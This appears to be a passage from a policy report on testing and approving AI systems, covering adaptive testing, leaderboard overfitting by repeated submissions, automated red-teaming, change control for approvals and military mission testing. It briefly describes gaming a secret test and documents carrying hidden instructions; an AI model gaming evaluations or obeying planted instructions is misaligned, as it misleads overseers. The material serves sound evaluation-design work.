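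*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the reasoning as a bet. R is the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the system's failure rate is above 2 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the bet is fair, because 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 ≈ 1. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching £20, however long the game lasts. So the tester can reject the 2 per cent rate as soon as R reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error. Repeating the bet against every possible failure rate, and keeping those that aren't rejected, gives a confidence sequence.

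These intervals are usually wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size, but being able to stop early can still save a lot of testing. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied the idea to 395 models' results on MMLU. Identifying the top three models took 6.2 per cent of the full set of answers, because most models could be ruled out early. Among only the 20 best models, it took 31 per cent.

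Early stopping is harder to combine with adaptive choice of questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a common stopping rule assumes questions arrive in random order, and that adaptive selection or a change in the model during testing can invalidate it. *CELEUS* (2026) handles adaptive selection with a betting method designed for it. A laboratory would have to use a similar method or adapt only the questions or only the test's length.

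### Reusing a secret test

Keeping questions secret doesn't fully protect a test if developers can submit systems repeatedly and see the scores. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50 per cent, slightly above or below by luck. The developer reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent on the hidden test, although the developer has learned nothing about the subject and would score about 50 per cent on new questions.

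*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simple defence for machine-learning competitions. The organizer reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, the random submissions above would almost always get the same reply and so reveal very little. However, an honest developer couldn't see a real improvement of 3 points. Reporting only pass or fail is safer still, but a developer who fails learns little about what to fix.

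An alternative, the reusable holdout, uses two sets of questions, one open and one secret. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a version called Thresholdout, in which a program compares a system's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the open score, which the developer could have worked out alone. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer has probably tuned the system to the open questions, and the program returns the secret score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering any queries.

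*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad guesses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the secret set's size. The Ladder also has a limit, as it weakens if one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed to keep the error within ε is roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. A vendor that submitted the same system through five laboratories would in effect have five accounts, so the test owner would need about five times as many questions for the same protection. The laboratories could avoid this by sharing a register of submissions, like the one Spencer recommends for security evaluations.

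Adaptive tests also overuse their best questions, because the program repeatedly selects the most informative ones. Li and colleagues reduced this by picking at random from the five most informative questions each time. Two tests from the same question bank still shared between 11 and 23 per cent of their questions.

### Replacing questions without changing the scale

Eventually the owner has to retire old questions. If the new ones are easier, next year's systems will appear to have improved even if they haven't. Test designers correct for this by equating, which puts scores from different versions on one scale. They usually do this by keeping some old questions in the new version as anchors.

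Suppose the anchor questions had an average difficulty of 0.4 in the old version but come out at 0.1 when the owner calibrates the new version separately. Their difficulty hasn't changed, so the new scale must be shifted by 0.3. Adding 0.3 to every new difficulty and ability puts the two versions on the same scale. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties has changed too, the owner also has to stretch the scale:

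b(old scale) = A × b(new scale) + B

where A is the ratio of the two spreads and B is the remaining shift. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, take a slightly different route for language models. They hold the values of all earlier questions fixed while estimating those of a new set, so the new questions join the existing scale directly.

Anchors have to stay secret longer than any other questions. If they leak, new models will do unusually well on them, and the owner may wrongly conclude that the other questions have become harder. Some anchors may also work differently in a new setting, such as another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checked for this by choosing as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty varied least between languages, then looking for questions whose difficulty shifted relative to them.

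A laboratory can keep a copy of an old AI model and give it new questions years later. Unlike a person, the model will not have learned or forgotten anything in the meantime. The old models' scores can then link the old and new tests, even if the anchor questions have leaked to newer models. The laboratory needs its own copies because a developer can withdraw an online service. By February 2026, Zheng and colleagues could reach only 34 of their 38 models.

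Errors also build up when each version is linked only to the one before. If every link adds an independent error of 0.1 units, nine links add √9 × 0.1 = 0.3 units. A question bank that changes every month, as China's standard recommends, would accumulate that much error in nine months unless its owner linked each version to the original scale.

### Generated tests and automated red-teaming

A program can write test questions faster than experts can and tailor them to one system. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, try to do this while keeping a common scale. Their program combines a plain request with one or more complications, such as a role-play or a limit on length. It looks for combinations that the target system handles correctly about half the time, since those are the most informative. Nine reference models then each attempt every new question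 40 times, which places it on the same scale as the existing questions.

The short adaptive test worked well for models within the range of the reference panel. For five new models, its scores differed from those of a much longer test by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average, depending on the skill. Outside the panel's range, the average difference reached 0.74. On refusing harmful requests, the reference models ranged in ability from −0.76 to 1.05. The short test put one new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 4.91, and the longer test put it at 3.60. Adding 47 generated questions lowered the estimate to between 3.1 and 3.3. The new questions helped, but their difficulty is hard to measure if none of the reference models can handle them.

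Automated red-teaming instead aims to find failures. A program, often another language model, keeps changing its prompts until the target does something it shouldn't. This is a good way to find failures that a random sample would miss, and one confirmed failure can be enough reason to fix or reject a system. But the share of prompts that cause failures is not the system's failure rate, because the program concentrated on prompts that looked likely to work.

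A tester can oversample risky cases and still estimate a failure rate if the sampling probabilities are known. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's real requests are routine and 10 per cent are risky, and the tester takes 100 at random from each group. The system fails on one routine request and ten risky ones. Its raw failure rate is 11 in 200, or 5.5 per cent, but the correct estimate for real use is

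0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

A red-teaming program that invents prompts as it goes has no such probabilities, so nobody can make this correction.

An adaptive test also gives two systems different attacks. A laboratory can make the comparison fairer by using the same attack program, the same list of harmful goals and the same number of attempts for every system. The score then measures how well each system resists that program over that many attempts, and a better attack could reverse the systems' ranking.

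### Stronger models, mixed skills and appeals

The most serious objection to IRT-based tests is that laboratories have to calibrate them on older models. If none of those models answered some of the questions correctly, the calibration treats those questions as about equally hard. A stronger model will quickly reach them, and the test can then no longer measure that model precisely. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend updating the calibration regularly.

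When Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. That is tolerable, but not all the later models were stronger, and scores for stronger models are harder to predict. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested, on 19 benchmarks, 11 methods that predict a full score from a few questions. Accuracy fell markedly on models stronger than those used for calibration, and few methods then beat a plain average over random questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) got a similar result when it calibrated on weaker models and tested only the top 30 per cent. Random sampling beat all but one method, which it roughly tied.

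So a laboratory testing a new leading model should probably use random questions, or at least check the adaptive score against a random sample. Adaptive selection is better suited to routine checks on systems well within the calibrated range.

Another problem is that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise calibration than the large groups of people who take human examinations, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gets more information from each answer by taking into account which wrong option a model chose, and finds that this allows calibration with fewer models. Calibrating on people is another option, as with the medical bank, but a question that is hard for people may be easy for AI.

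A single ability score can also hide differences between skills. A system may refuse direct requests for harmful information but comply when the request is hidden in a document. An average of the two would be of little use to an agency that mainly processes documents. However, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a small number of abilities explained most of language models' performance. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a general ability together with separate ones for each subject, and reports more reliable rankings than competing methods. But Hofmann and colleagues chose one ability per benchmark after getting worse results with several per benchmark or one across all six. For government testing, it seems safest to report a separate score for each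 skill that affects the decision.

Even within one skill, questions may overlap, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next right too. The essay *Enough is enough* explains that simply adding up the information from such questions overstates the score's precision. The laboratory then stops testing too early. It can check for this by testing some systems twice with different questions and seeing whether the scores vary more than the standard error predicts.

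Vendors may also find an adaptive result easier to challenge. A vendor that failed could correctly object that a competitor got different questions. The laboratory could reply that the competitor's questions were probably harder, since the program gives harder questions to systems that do well, and that the scoring allows for the difference. Medical and nursing candidates accept that reasoning, but their examinations are calibrated on thousands of people. A vendor could reasonably ask which models the laboratory used for calibration, how old they were and whether its own system fell outside their range. The laboratory could settle many disputes by giving both systems the same set of reserve questions.

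### Making an adaptive test auditable

An auditor can check a fixed suite by confirming that the laboratory asked every question and marked the answers correctly. With an adaptive test, the auditor also has to check why the laboratory chose those questions and why it stopped, which is possible only if the laboratory set the rules for both before it saw any results.

| What to fix in advance | What this prevents |
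|---|---|
| The question bank, the values for each question and the models behind them | Recalibration that favours one system |
| The starting question, selection rule and random seed | Hand-picked questions |
| The quota for each subject | Different mixes of subjects for different systems |
| The stopping rule and the minimum and maximum lengths | Stopping at a convenient moment |
| The system's settings, the number of attempts and the grader | Score differences that come from the set-up |
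| The range of abilities the bank can measure, and what happens outside it | Precise-looking scores for systems the bank can't measure |
| The pass mark and how uncertainty affects the decision | Moving the line after a close result |
| What the vendor learns and how often it may try again | Gradual leaks of the secret questions |

The laboratory also has to keep a complete log of each test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, stresses this because different paths through a test make results harder to compare and reproduce. With the log, the question bank and the random seed, a second laboratory can rerun the selection program and confirm every choice of question without access to the AI system. It would still need to repeat some of the questions on the system to check that the recorded answers are typical.

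Accredited laboratories already follow similar rules for other kinds of measurement, since ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to validate their methods and agree on a decision rule. But a certificate would be easier to defend if every system faced the same questions. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a small fixed set where comparability and simplicity matter most, and adaptive selection where efficiency matters most. A laboratory could combine a secret fixed set with Wald's stopping rule by asking the questions in the same random order each time. This would lose some of the efficiency of adaptive selection, but a vendor whose system failed could not blame the way the laboratory chose its questions.

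## How can an approval stay valid when the system keeps changing?

An approval can stay valid after a change if the authority agrees in advance which changes need new tests and who will run them. Governments already do this for security products, medical devices, defence software and cloud services. The same approach could keep an AI system's approval valid through frequent small changes, but a new model would usually still need a full test. If that test is slow, it can take up much of the time before the next model appears.

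### How long a test result lasts

Suppose a full test takes T days, a new version appears every R days, and testing starts on the day each version goes into service. A version then has a valid result for at most

(R − T) / R

of its time in service. If T is 30 and R is 90, that is two-thirds. If T is as long as R or longer, no version ever has a valid result while it is current.

An interval of 90 days between releases is realistic for leading models. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. It launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis was ranking Fable 5.2 on 17 November, so Fable 5.2 came out at most 161 days later. Prompts and filters might change every two weeks.

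| Days between changes | 1-day test | 7-day test | 30-day test | 60-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 93% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 99% | 92% | 67% | 33% |
| 161 | 99% | 96% | 81% | 63% |

The government stage of the Go encryption module's validation took at least 342 days, which would put every row at zero.

If testers get each version L days before release, the share rises to (R − T + L) / R, up to a maximum of 1. The 30-day government access period in the United States could therefore cover an entire 30-day test.

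An agency can also keep using the old version until the new one passes. It then always has an approved system, but it gets each new version T days late, and the provider has to keep the old version available. If T is longer than R and the laboratory tests one version at a time, the delay grows. With 120-day tests and a new version every 90 days, the result for the first version comes 120 days after its release, the second 150 days after its own release, and the third 180 days after. To stop the delay from growing, the laboratory has to skip versions or test several at once.

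### Changes without a new version number

The formula assumes that the agency knows when the system has changed. Many changes leave the version number alone.

| Part | Example of a change | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the model | The provider retrains or compresses the model but keeps its name | Any answer |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | Someone adds a request to be brief | Warnings and caveats, which may disappear |
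| Tools | The system gains permission to send email | Mistakes, which can now become actions |
| Retrieval data, the documents the system searches | Someone uploads a new manual, or a document with hidden instructions | The facts in its answers, or its behaviour |
| Safety filters | The provider blocks more questions about hacking | Legitimate security work |
| Users | A second department starts using the system | Types of request that the tests did not include |

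*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to a defined service, including its version, tools, data, users and permitted uses. The finding should not carry over automatically to another workflow or group of users, and an updated model needs a new assessment. This is the right starting point, but if every change in the table required a full test, an agency would rarely have a valid approval.

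### How existing programmes handle change

| Programme | Who decides whether a change is large | Automatic evidence | What triggers a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance continuity | The government authority, using the developer's analysis | None required, though developers can automate their regression tests | A major change, or several minor ones that add up to one |
| FDA change control plan | The FDA, when it approves the plan | None required, but the manufacturer must run agreed tests | A significant change outside the plan, or one that the manufacturer did not test as agreed |
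| Continuous authority to operate | The development team, under rules that a defence official has accepted | Scans and tests of each update, and live security monitoring | The official's decision that security or monitoring is no longer good enough |
| FedRAMP 20x | The cloud provider | Frequent checks of security measures | A change of certification class, and in any case a yearly assessment |

### Assurance continuity

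Countries that recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates share minimum rules for changed products, which the Common Criteria Development Board maintains. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) describes the process:

1. The developer changes the product and runs regression tests.
2. It writes an impact analysis report, which lists each change and the evidence that the change affects.
3. The government authority decides whether the effect on the original evaluation is minor or major.
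4. If the effect is minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing. If it is major, a laboratory evaluates the new version, reusing any earlier results that still apply.

This kind of maintenance can usually continue for two years after certification. It does not cover new methods of attack, so the certificate holder can request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks.

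CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025) shows how much the process relies on the developer. CertAgent issues the digital certificates that computers use to identify one another. The company made two improvements, fixed four faults and rated all six changes minor. One fault had occasionally put the wrong dates in certificates when the software was busy, so the company checked the repair with more than a million requests to each of four functions. Another repair closed a gap that could have let an attacker run malicious code in a user's browser. The company called this repair minor because it did not alter the security functions covered by the evaluation, although a change rated minor on that basis can still matter a good deal to users.

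Small changes can also add up. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which runs Japan's certification scheme, asks developers to check the total change since the original certification as well as the change since the last version. Under IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, approved maintenance does not extend the certificate's expiry date.

The process starts only once a product has a certificate. Huynh points out in *A Multi Level Model for Common Criteria Certificate Maintenance* that updates also arrive during the first evaluation.

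### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the manufacturer submit a plan with a list of intended changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. When the manufacturer later makes a listed change, it can release the new version without another application if that version passes the agreed tests. The current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps the plan's three parts.

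One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows this if sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the monitor detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

If the original sensitivity was 90 per cent and the margin is two points, the manufacturer has to show that the new figure is above 88 per cent. A retrained model that detects 905 of 1,000 emergencies has a sensitivity of 90.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 88.7 to 92.3, so it passes. If it detects 181 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval starts at about 86.4, so it fails. The plan should therefore set the sample size as well as the margin.

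In the FDA's example, retraining might also enable the monitor to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would need a new application to add that claim, because the plan contains no tests for it. Another hypothetical manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan for ventilator software but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it also needs a new application.

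The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. If manufacturers compared only with the previous version, and each update were allowed to lose one percentage point, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing a test.

Advance approval works well where the product has one task and a measurable error rate. The FDA wants plans to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every ability the next version will gain. An agency could still write a plan for the parts it controls, such as the prompt and the documents.

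### Continuous authority to operate

In the US Defense Department, an official must accept a system's security risks before the system can operate. Traditionally, the official's approval followed a single review and lasted for a fixed period, often three years. Under a continuous authority to operate, the official instead approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software. The team can then release updates without waiting for another approval.

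The department set three main conditions in 2022. The team must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend the system against attacks, and secure its software supply chain, including the tools and outside code it uses. Automated tools scan and test each update before release. The official can withdraw the authority if the team stops meeting the conditions.

This removes most of the delay, but the scans mainly look for security flaws. An AI update could pass all of them and still give worse answers, so an AI team would also have to test the system's answers.

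### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP made a similar change to cloud approval in 2026. Providers used to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). In June, FedRAMP announced in *Propelling Change* (2026) that its new route to certification, 20x, was no longer a pilot. It will stop taking applications for the older route in June 2027.

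Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider sorts each significant change into one of these types:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
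| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customer data | Give notice 30 business days before starting, send final plans 10 business days before, and report afterwards |
| Change of certification class | Moving the service to a different class | Get a new assessment |

An agency may therefore find out about a new model two weeks after it went live. That may be acceptable if the agency is only concerned with where its data goes, but it is too late if it needs to know whether the model's answers are still good.

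Providers have an incentive to put a change in a lighter category. To discourage this, FedRAMP requires them to keep records of each decision for inspection. It can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to seek approval in advance.

Much of the evidence comes from automatic checks of Key Security Indicators, which show whether security measures are in place and working. During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required these checks at least every seven days, or every three days for some services. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) adds a yearly assessment of all the indicators, usually by an outside assessor. The assessor must examine the measures, not just documents or screenshots. Providers that neglect these ongoing duties lose their certification, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

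### A worked scheme for an AI system

An approval scheme for AI can combine parts of these programmes. Suppose a government office uses an AI system to answer 10,000 staff questions a week about purchasing rules. A company hosts the model, while the office controls the prompt, the documents and the list of users.

The office first makes a fingerprint of the approved configuration. It lists the model version, prompt, tools, filters, settings and permitted users in a file, then runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short code. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the code changes. The office's software regularly rebuilds the file from the live system and raises an alarm if the code doesn't match an approved one. The documents the system uses change too often to include in the file, so it records the approved sources and the rules for adding to them instead.

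The office can't fingerprint weights that it doesn't hold, so it needs a contract in which the provider promises not to change the model without changing its version name. It can also ask the system the same set of questions every day and check whether the answers change, although this could miss a subtle change to the model.

The office then decides which tests each change needs before it goes live:

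| Change or event | Test |
|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt, a filter setting or a batch of documents | Regression suite |
| New model or weights | Full test |
| A tool that can take actions, or wider permissions | Full test |
| New users or a new use | Full test of the affected tasks |
| A failed regression suite that the office can't explain | Full test |
| A serious incident or a new method of attack | Full test of the affected area |
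| Ten small changes since the last full test | Full test |

The regression suite has 400 questions and runs overnight. As in the FDA's plans, the office compares the results with those of both the previous version and the last version to pass a full test. If a change spoils one answer in 100, the suite has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled answer. If it spoils one in 1,000, the chance is 33 per cent. If the suite wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless changes, an office that makes one change a week will also spend time investigating two or three false alarms a year.

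After release, reviewers check 200 randomly chosen answers each week. If the system normally gets 2 per cent wrong, they should find about four errors. The office investigates if they find nine or more, which would happen by chance about once a year. Staff can also report bad answers, but reports alone would miss mistakes that nobody noticed.

The approval expires 180 days after the last full test, even if the system hasn't changed, because attackers and users will have found new ways to use it by then. Lawmakers have chosen similar intervals for audits of large AI developers. An Illinois law requires audits every year from 2028, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months (Kalkar et al.). A developer that releases a model at least every 161 days will release at least two between yearly audits.

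Finally, the office keeps the last approved configuration ready and practises switching back to it. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. For a hosted model, switching back depends on the provider keeping the old version running. It can also restore an old security flaw, so the office has to check that the earlier version is still safe.

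### Small changes with large effects

A critic could object that the office can't know which changes are small. In the Common Criteria rules, CCDB warns that a change to a tiny part of a product can have far-reaching effects on the evaluation, and that no fixed method can identify them all. The problem is worse for AI because one new sentence in a system prompt can influence every answer, whereas in ordinary software an engineer can often trace which functions a change touches.

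The scheme sorts changes by what they could affect, not by how much text or code they alter. Even a one-word change to the prompt goes through the regression suite. The suite catches common problems but could miss a rare, serious one.

The office can measure how often that happens by fully testing one in ten small changes, chosen at random. If 20 of these full tests find nothing that the regression suite missed, the share of small changes with a missed problem is probably below 14 per cent, which is not very reassuring. At one small change a week, collecting those 20 results would take almost four years. Agencies with similar systems could pool their results and learn much faster.

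### Harm before the alarm

Monitoring finds a problem only after the system has made mistakes. Suppose an update passes the tests but raises the office's error rate from 2 to 5 per cent, so that the system now gives 500 wrong answers a week. Each week, reviewers check 200 answers and have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least nine errors. The alarm therefore comes after a week and a half on average, when the system has already given about 750 wrong answers.

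A phased release reduces the damage. If the office sends only 5 per cent of questions to the new version at first, that version answers 500 questions a week and gets 25 wrong. Reviewers still check 200 of its answers, so the alarm comes just as quickly, after about 38 wrong answers instead of 750. But the trial takes time, and after two weeks without an alarm there is still about an 11 per cent chance that the reviewers have missed an update this bad.

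This works for purchasing advice because staff can usually correct a wrong answer. It is not enough when one mistake could send secret data to the wrong person or delete the only copy of a record, since going back to the old version would not undo the damage. The office could first run the new version in the background, where it receives real requests but can't act on them. Once the system is live, the office should either require a person to approve each action that risks such damage or deny the system the tools to take it.

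## How is an AI system tested for a particular mission?

The tester identifies the tasks and conditions the mission will involve, then tries the AI system on those tasks, under those conditions, with the people who will use it. The tester also sets separate limits on mistakes that would be unacceptable in that mission. Armed forces have long tested equipment this way, but their procedures suit narrow AI systems, such as those that pick out vehicles in photographs, better than they suit chatbots and agents. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has wanted leading new models in service within 30 days of release.

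### Why a general score doesn't transfer

A score is an average over the cases in a test, so a different mix of cases gives a different score even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose an AI system plans fuel deliveries from field reports. It gets 98 per cent of plans right when the reports are complete, but only 70 per cent when some are missing or contradictory. If 80 per cent of the cases in a public test suite are the easy kind, its score is

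0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4 per cent

If only 30 per cent of the cases in a war are easy, the same system scores

0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 70 = 78.4 per cent

A different mix can also reverse the order of two systems:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Public suite, 80% easy | Mission, 30% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 70% | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| System B | 92% | 84% | 90.4% | 86.4% |

An agency that chose System A for its better public score would get nearly 60 per cent more wrong plans in the field than with System B.

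Systems that search for rare objects are even more sensitive to the mix. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of the images that contain a missile launcher and 5 per cent of those that don't. If half the test images contain a launcher, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. If 1 image in 100 contains one, the share of correct alarms, or precision, is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 per cent

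The model finds the same share of launchers as before, but analysts now get more than five false alarms for each real one.

### Building an operational profile

An operational profile is a list of the tasks and conditions that a system will meet in a mission, with the frequency of each. For the fuel planner, the tester would start by listing the kinds of request in the unit's records. The tester would then ask experienced planners what makes a request difficult, such as missing reports, damaged roads or a sudden change of orders. Finally, the tester would estimate how often each combination of request and difficulty occurs, collect test cases for each, and weight the results by frequency.

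Peacetime records can mislead, because most reports may be complete in an exercise and few in a war. The tester should therefore calculate the score under several plausible profiles. If the share of easy cases could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent, System A's score ranges from 75.6 to 81.2 per cent. An agency that requires a score of 80 per cent would have to decide how severe a war to prepare for. The profile may also have to be kept secret, since it shows what the unit expects to face.

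An agency can reuse public results if the publisher reports each group of cases separately and the hard cases really do resemble the mission's. The margin of error will be wider, though. For groups with weight w, success rate p and n test cases, it is

1.96 × √(sum of w²p(1 − p)/n over all the groups)

A public suite with 320 easy and 80 hard cases would measure System A's mission score to within about seven percentage points. A new test of the same length, with 46 easy and 354 hard cases, would measure it to within 3.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hard cases.

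### Rare cases with high costs

A weighted average can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 fuel requests are for medical evacuation helicopters. A system that mishandled all ten would score only a tenth of a percentage point lower.

One way to choose between AI systems for a mission is to compare how serious their mistakes are. Suppose about 10 in every 10,000 requests are medical. One planner mishandles 1 per cent of ordinary requests and 20 per cent of medical ones, while another mishandles 3 per cent and 5 per cent. The first makes fewer mistakes overall, about 102 per 10,000 requests compared with 300. But the second is the better choice if one failed medical request is worse than about 133 ordinary mistakes. Officers may not agree on exactly how much worse it is, but they can probably agree on whether it is more or less than 133 times as bad.

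The tester can also set a separate minimum score for the rare cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system handles at least 95 per cent of medical requests correctly, the tester needs to see it handle 59 of them without a mistake. A random sample would need about 59,000 requests to include that many medical ones, so the tester has to collect or write them deliberately. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the unit needs testers who look for failures and people who can stop a bad plan.

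### Developmental and operational tests

Defence testing usually starts with developmental tests, in which engineers check whether a system meets its technical requirements while it is still being built. The results help the developer fix faults. The Pentagon published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for this stage.

Operational tests then show whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. Test agencies in the armed services run these tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the most important ones. For the cybersecurity part of these tests, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) includes operators, maintenance staff, network defenders and the help desk in the realistic environment.

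The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies operational testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It separates four sets of data:

| Data | Use | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking its learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes, so that both sides measure it the same way |
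| Independent test | Judging how it performs in operations | No |

The independent set is a form of sequestered test data. It has to represent real operations and share no items with the other sets. Testers can base it on the scenarios the military uses for planning, and it should account for faulty inputs and conditions that are new to the model. Under the manual, testers should also measure how closely their data match the real environment, which is in effect a check on the operational profile.

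Testers must examine the users and the system together to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. This can matter as much as the system's accuracy. In the war profile, System A gets 21.6 per cent of plans wrong. If its users catch 90 per cent of those mistakes, about 2 per cent of the final plans are wrong. If a more accurate system got only 5 per cent of plans wrong, but its users trusted it so much that they caught only 30 per cent of its mistakes, 3.5 per cent of the final plans would be wrong.

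Users also need time to check the system's output. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. If a team needed half an hour to check each target, 21 teams would have to work around the clock to keep up. The military would learn little about checking at that pace from a test in which officers check ten targets without time pressure.

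### Simulation and field trials

Some conditions are too rare, dangerous or expensive to create for a test, so testers simulate them. Military simulations combine live elements (real people using real equipment), virtual elements (real people using simulators) and constructive elements (simulated people using simulated equipment). A tester can fly one real drone alongside 50 simulated ones, or simulate a sensor failure to see what happens without losing an aircraft.

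The simulation must itself be checked before it is used for testing. Verification confirms that the software does what its designers intended, and validation that it resembles reality closely enough for the purpose. An official then accredits it, which in defence means accepting it for a particular use. Under the US manual, testers should focus these checks on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and surroundings.

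It is harder to judge whether a simulation is realistic enough for an AI system than for human trainees. A simulated forest may look convincing to a soldier, but a vision model may detect vehicles in it from some regularity in the graphics. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) warns that AI can rely on different features of the data than a person would, and advises developers to validate synthetic data with that in mind.

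Field trials expose the system to real terrain, weather and radio interference, and can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as the experience of some American start-ups in Ukraine suggests. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the autonomous drones these companies sent were error-prone and hard to repair, and that fairly basic jamming could defeat them. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and recommends revising them as testing goes on. It also argues for different safety rules in tests of uncrewed systems, because a crash doesn't put a crew at risk.

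Testing continues after the system enters service. Under the US manual, each programme must decide in advance what will trigger another test, and testers should support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version.

### What the US manual leaves out

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model, such as an image classifier, learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, such as ChatGPT, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The department said it would add both once test procedures had matured.

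The manual will need more than a small addition to cover commercial models. Under the manual, test agencies are expected to get access to the developer's training data, trained model and training methods. A defence contractor can agree to that when it builds a system for one customer, but the developer of a leading commercial model probably won't, so testers would have to rely more on what they can observe from outside.

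The department also wants its testers to share tools, and the manual makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for coordinating common software and infrastructure with the main testing offices. In April 2025, experts from two non-profit research organizations, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, presented the developmental test office's guidance and tools in a webinar, DAU's *DTE&A's Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025). The office's page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging, so testers have a growing collection to choose from but no standard set yet.

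### Accrediting geospatial models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US military and intelligence agencies. In August 2024, its director announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), which aimed to set a government standard for assessing computer vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024).

"Accreditation" has another meaning here. NGA (2024) says it evaluates the methods a programme uses to develop and test its model, and how robust those methods are. This resembles an assessment under ISO/IEC 17025, except that the assessors examine the model's maker instead of an independent laboratory. One such review could be useful to many missions, but a developer with excellent procedures could still produce a model that fails on snow-covered airfields if it had few pictures of them. Each user would therefore still need to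 check the model on its own images.

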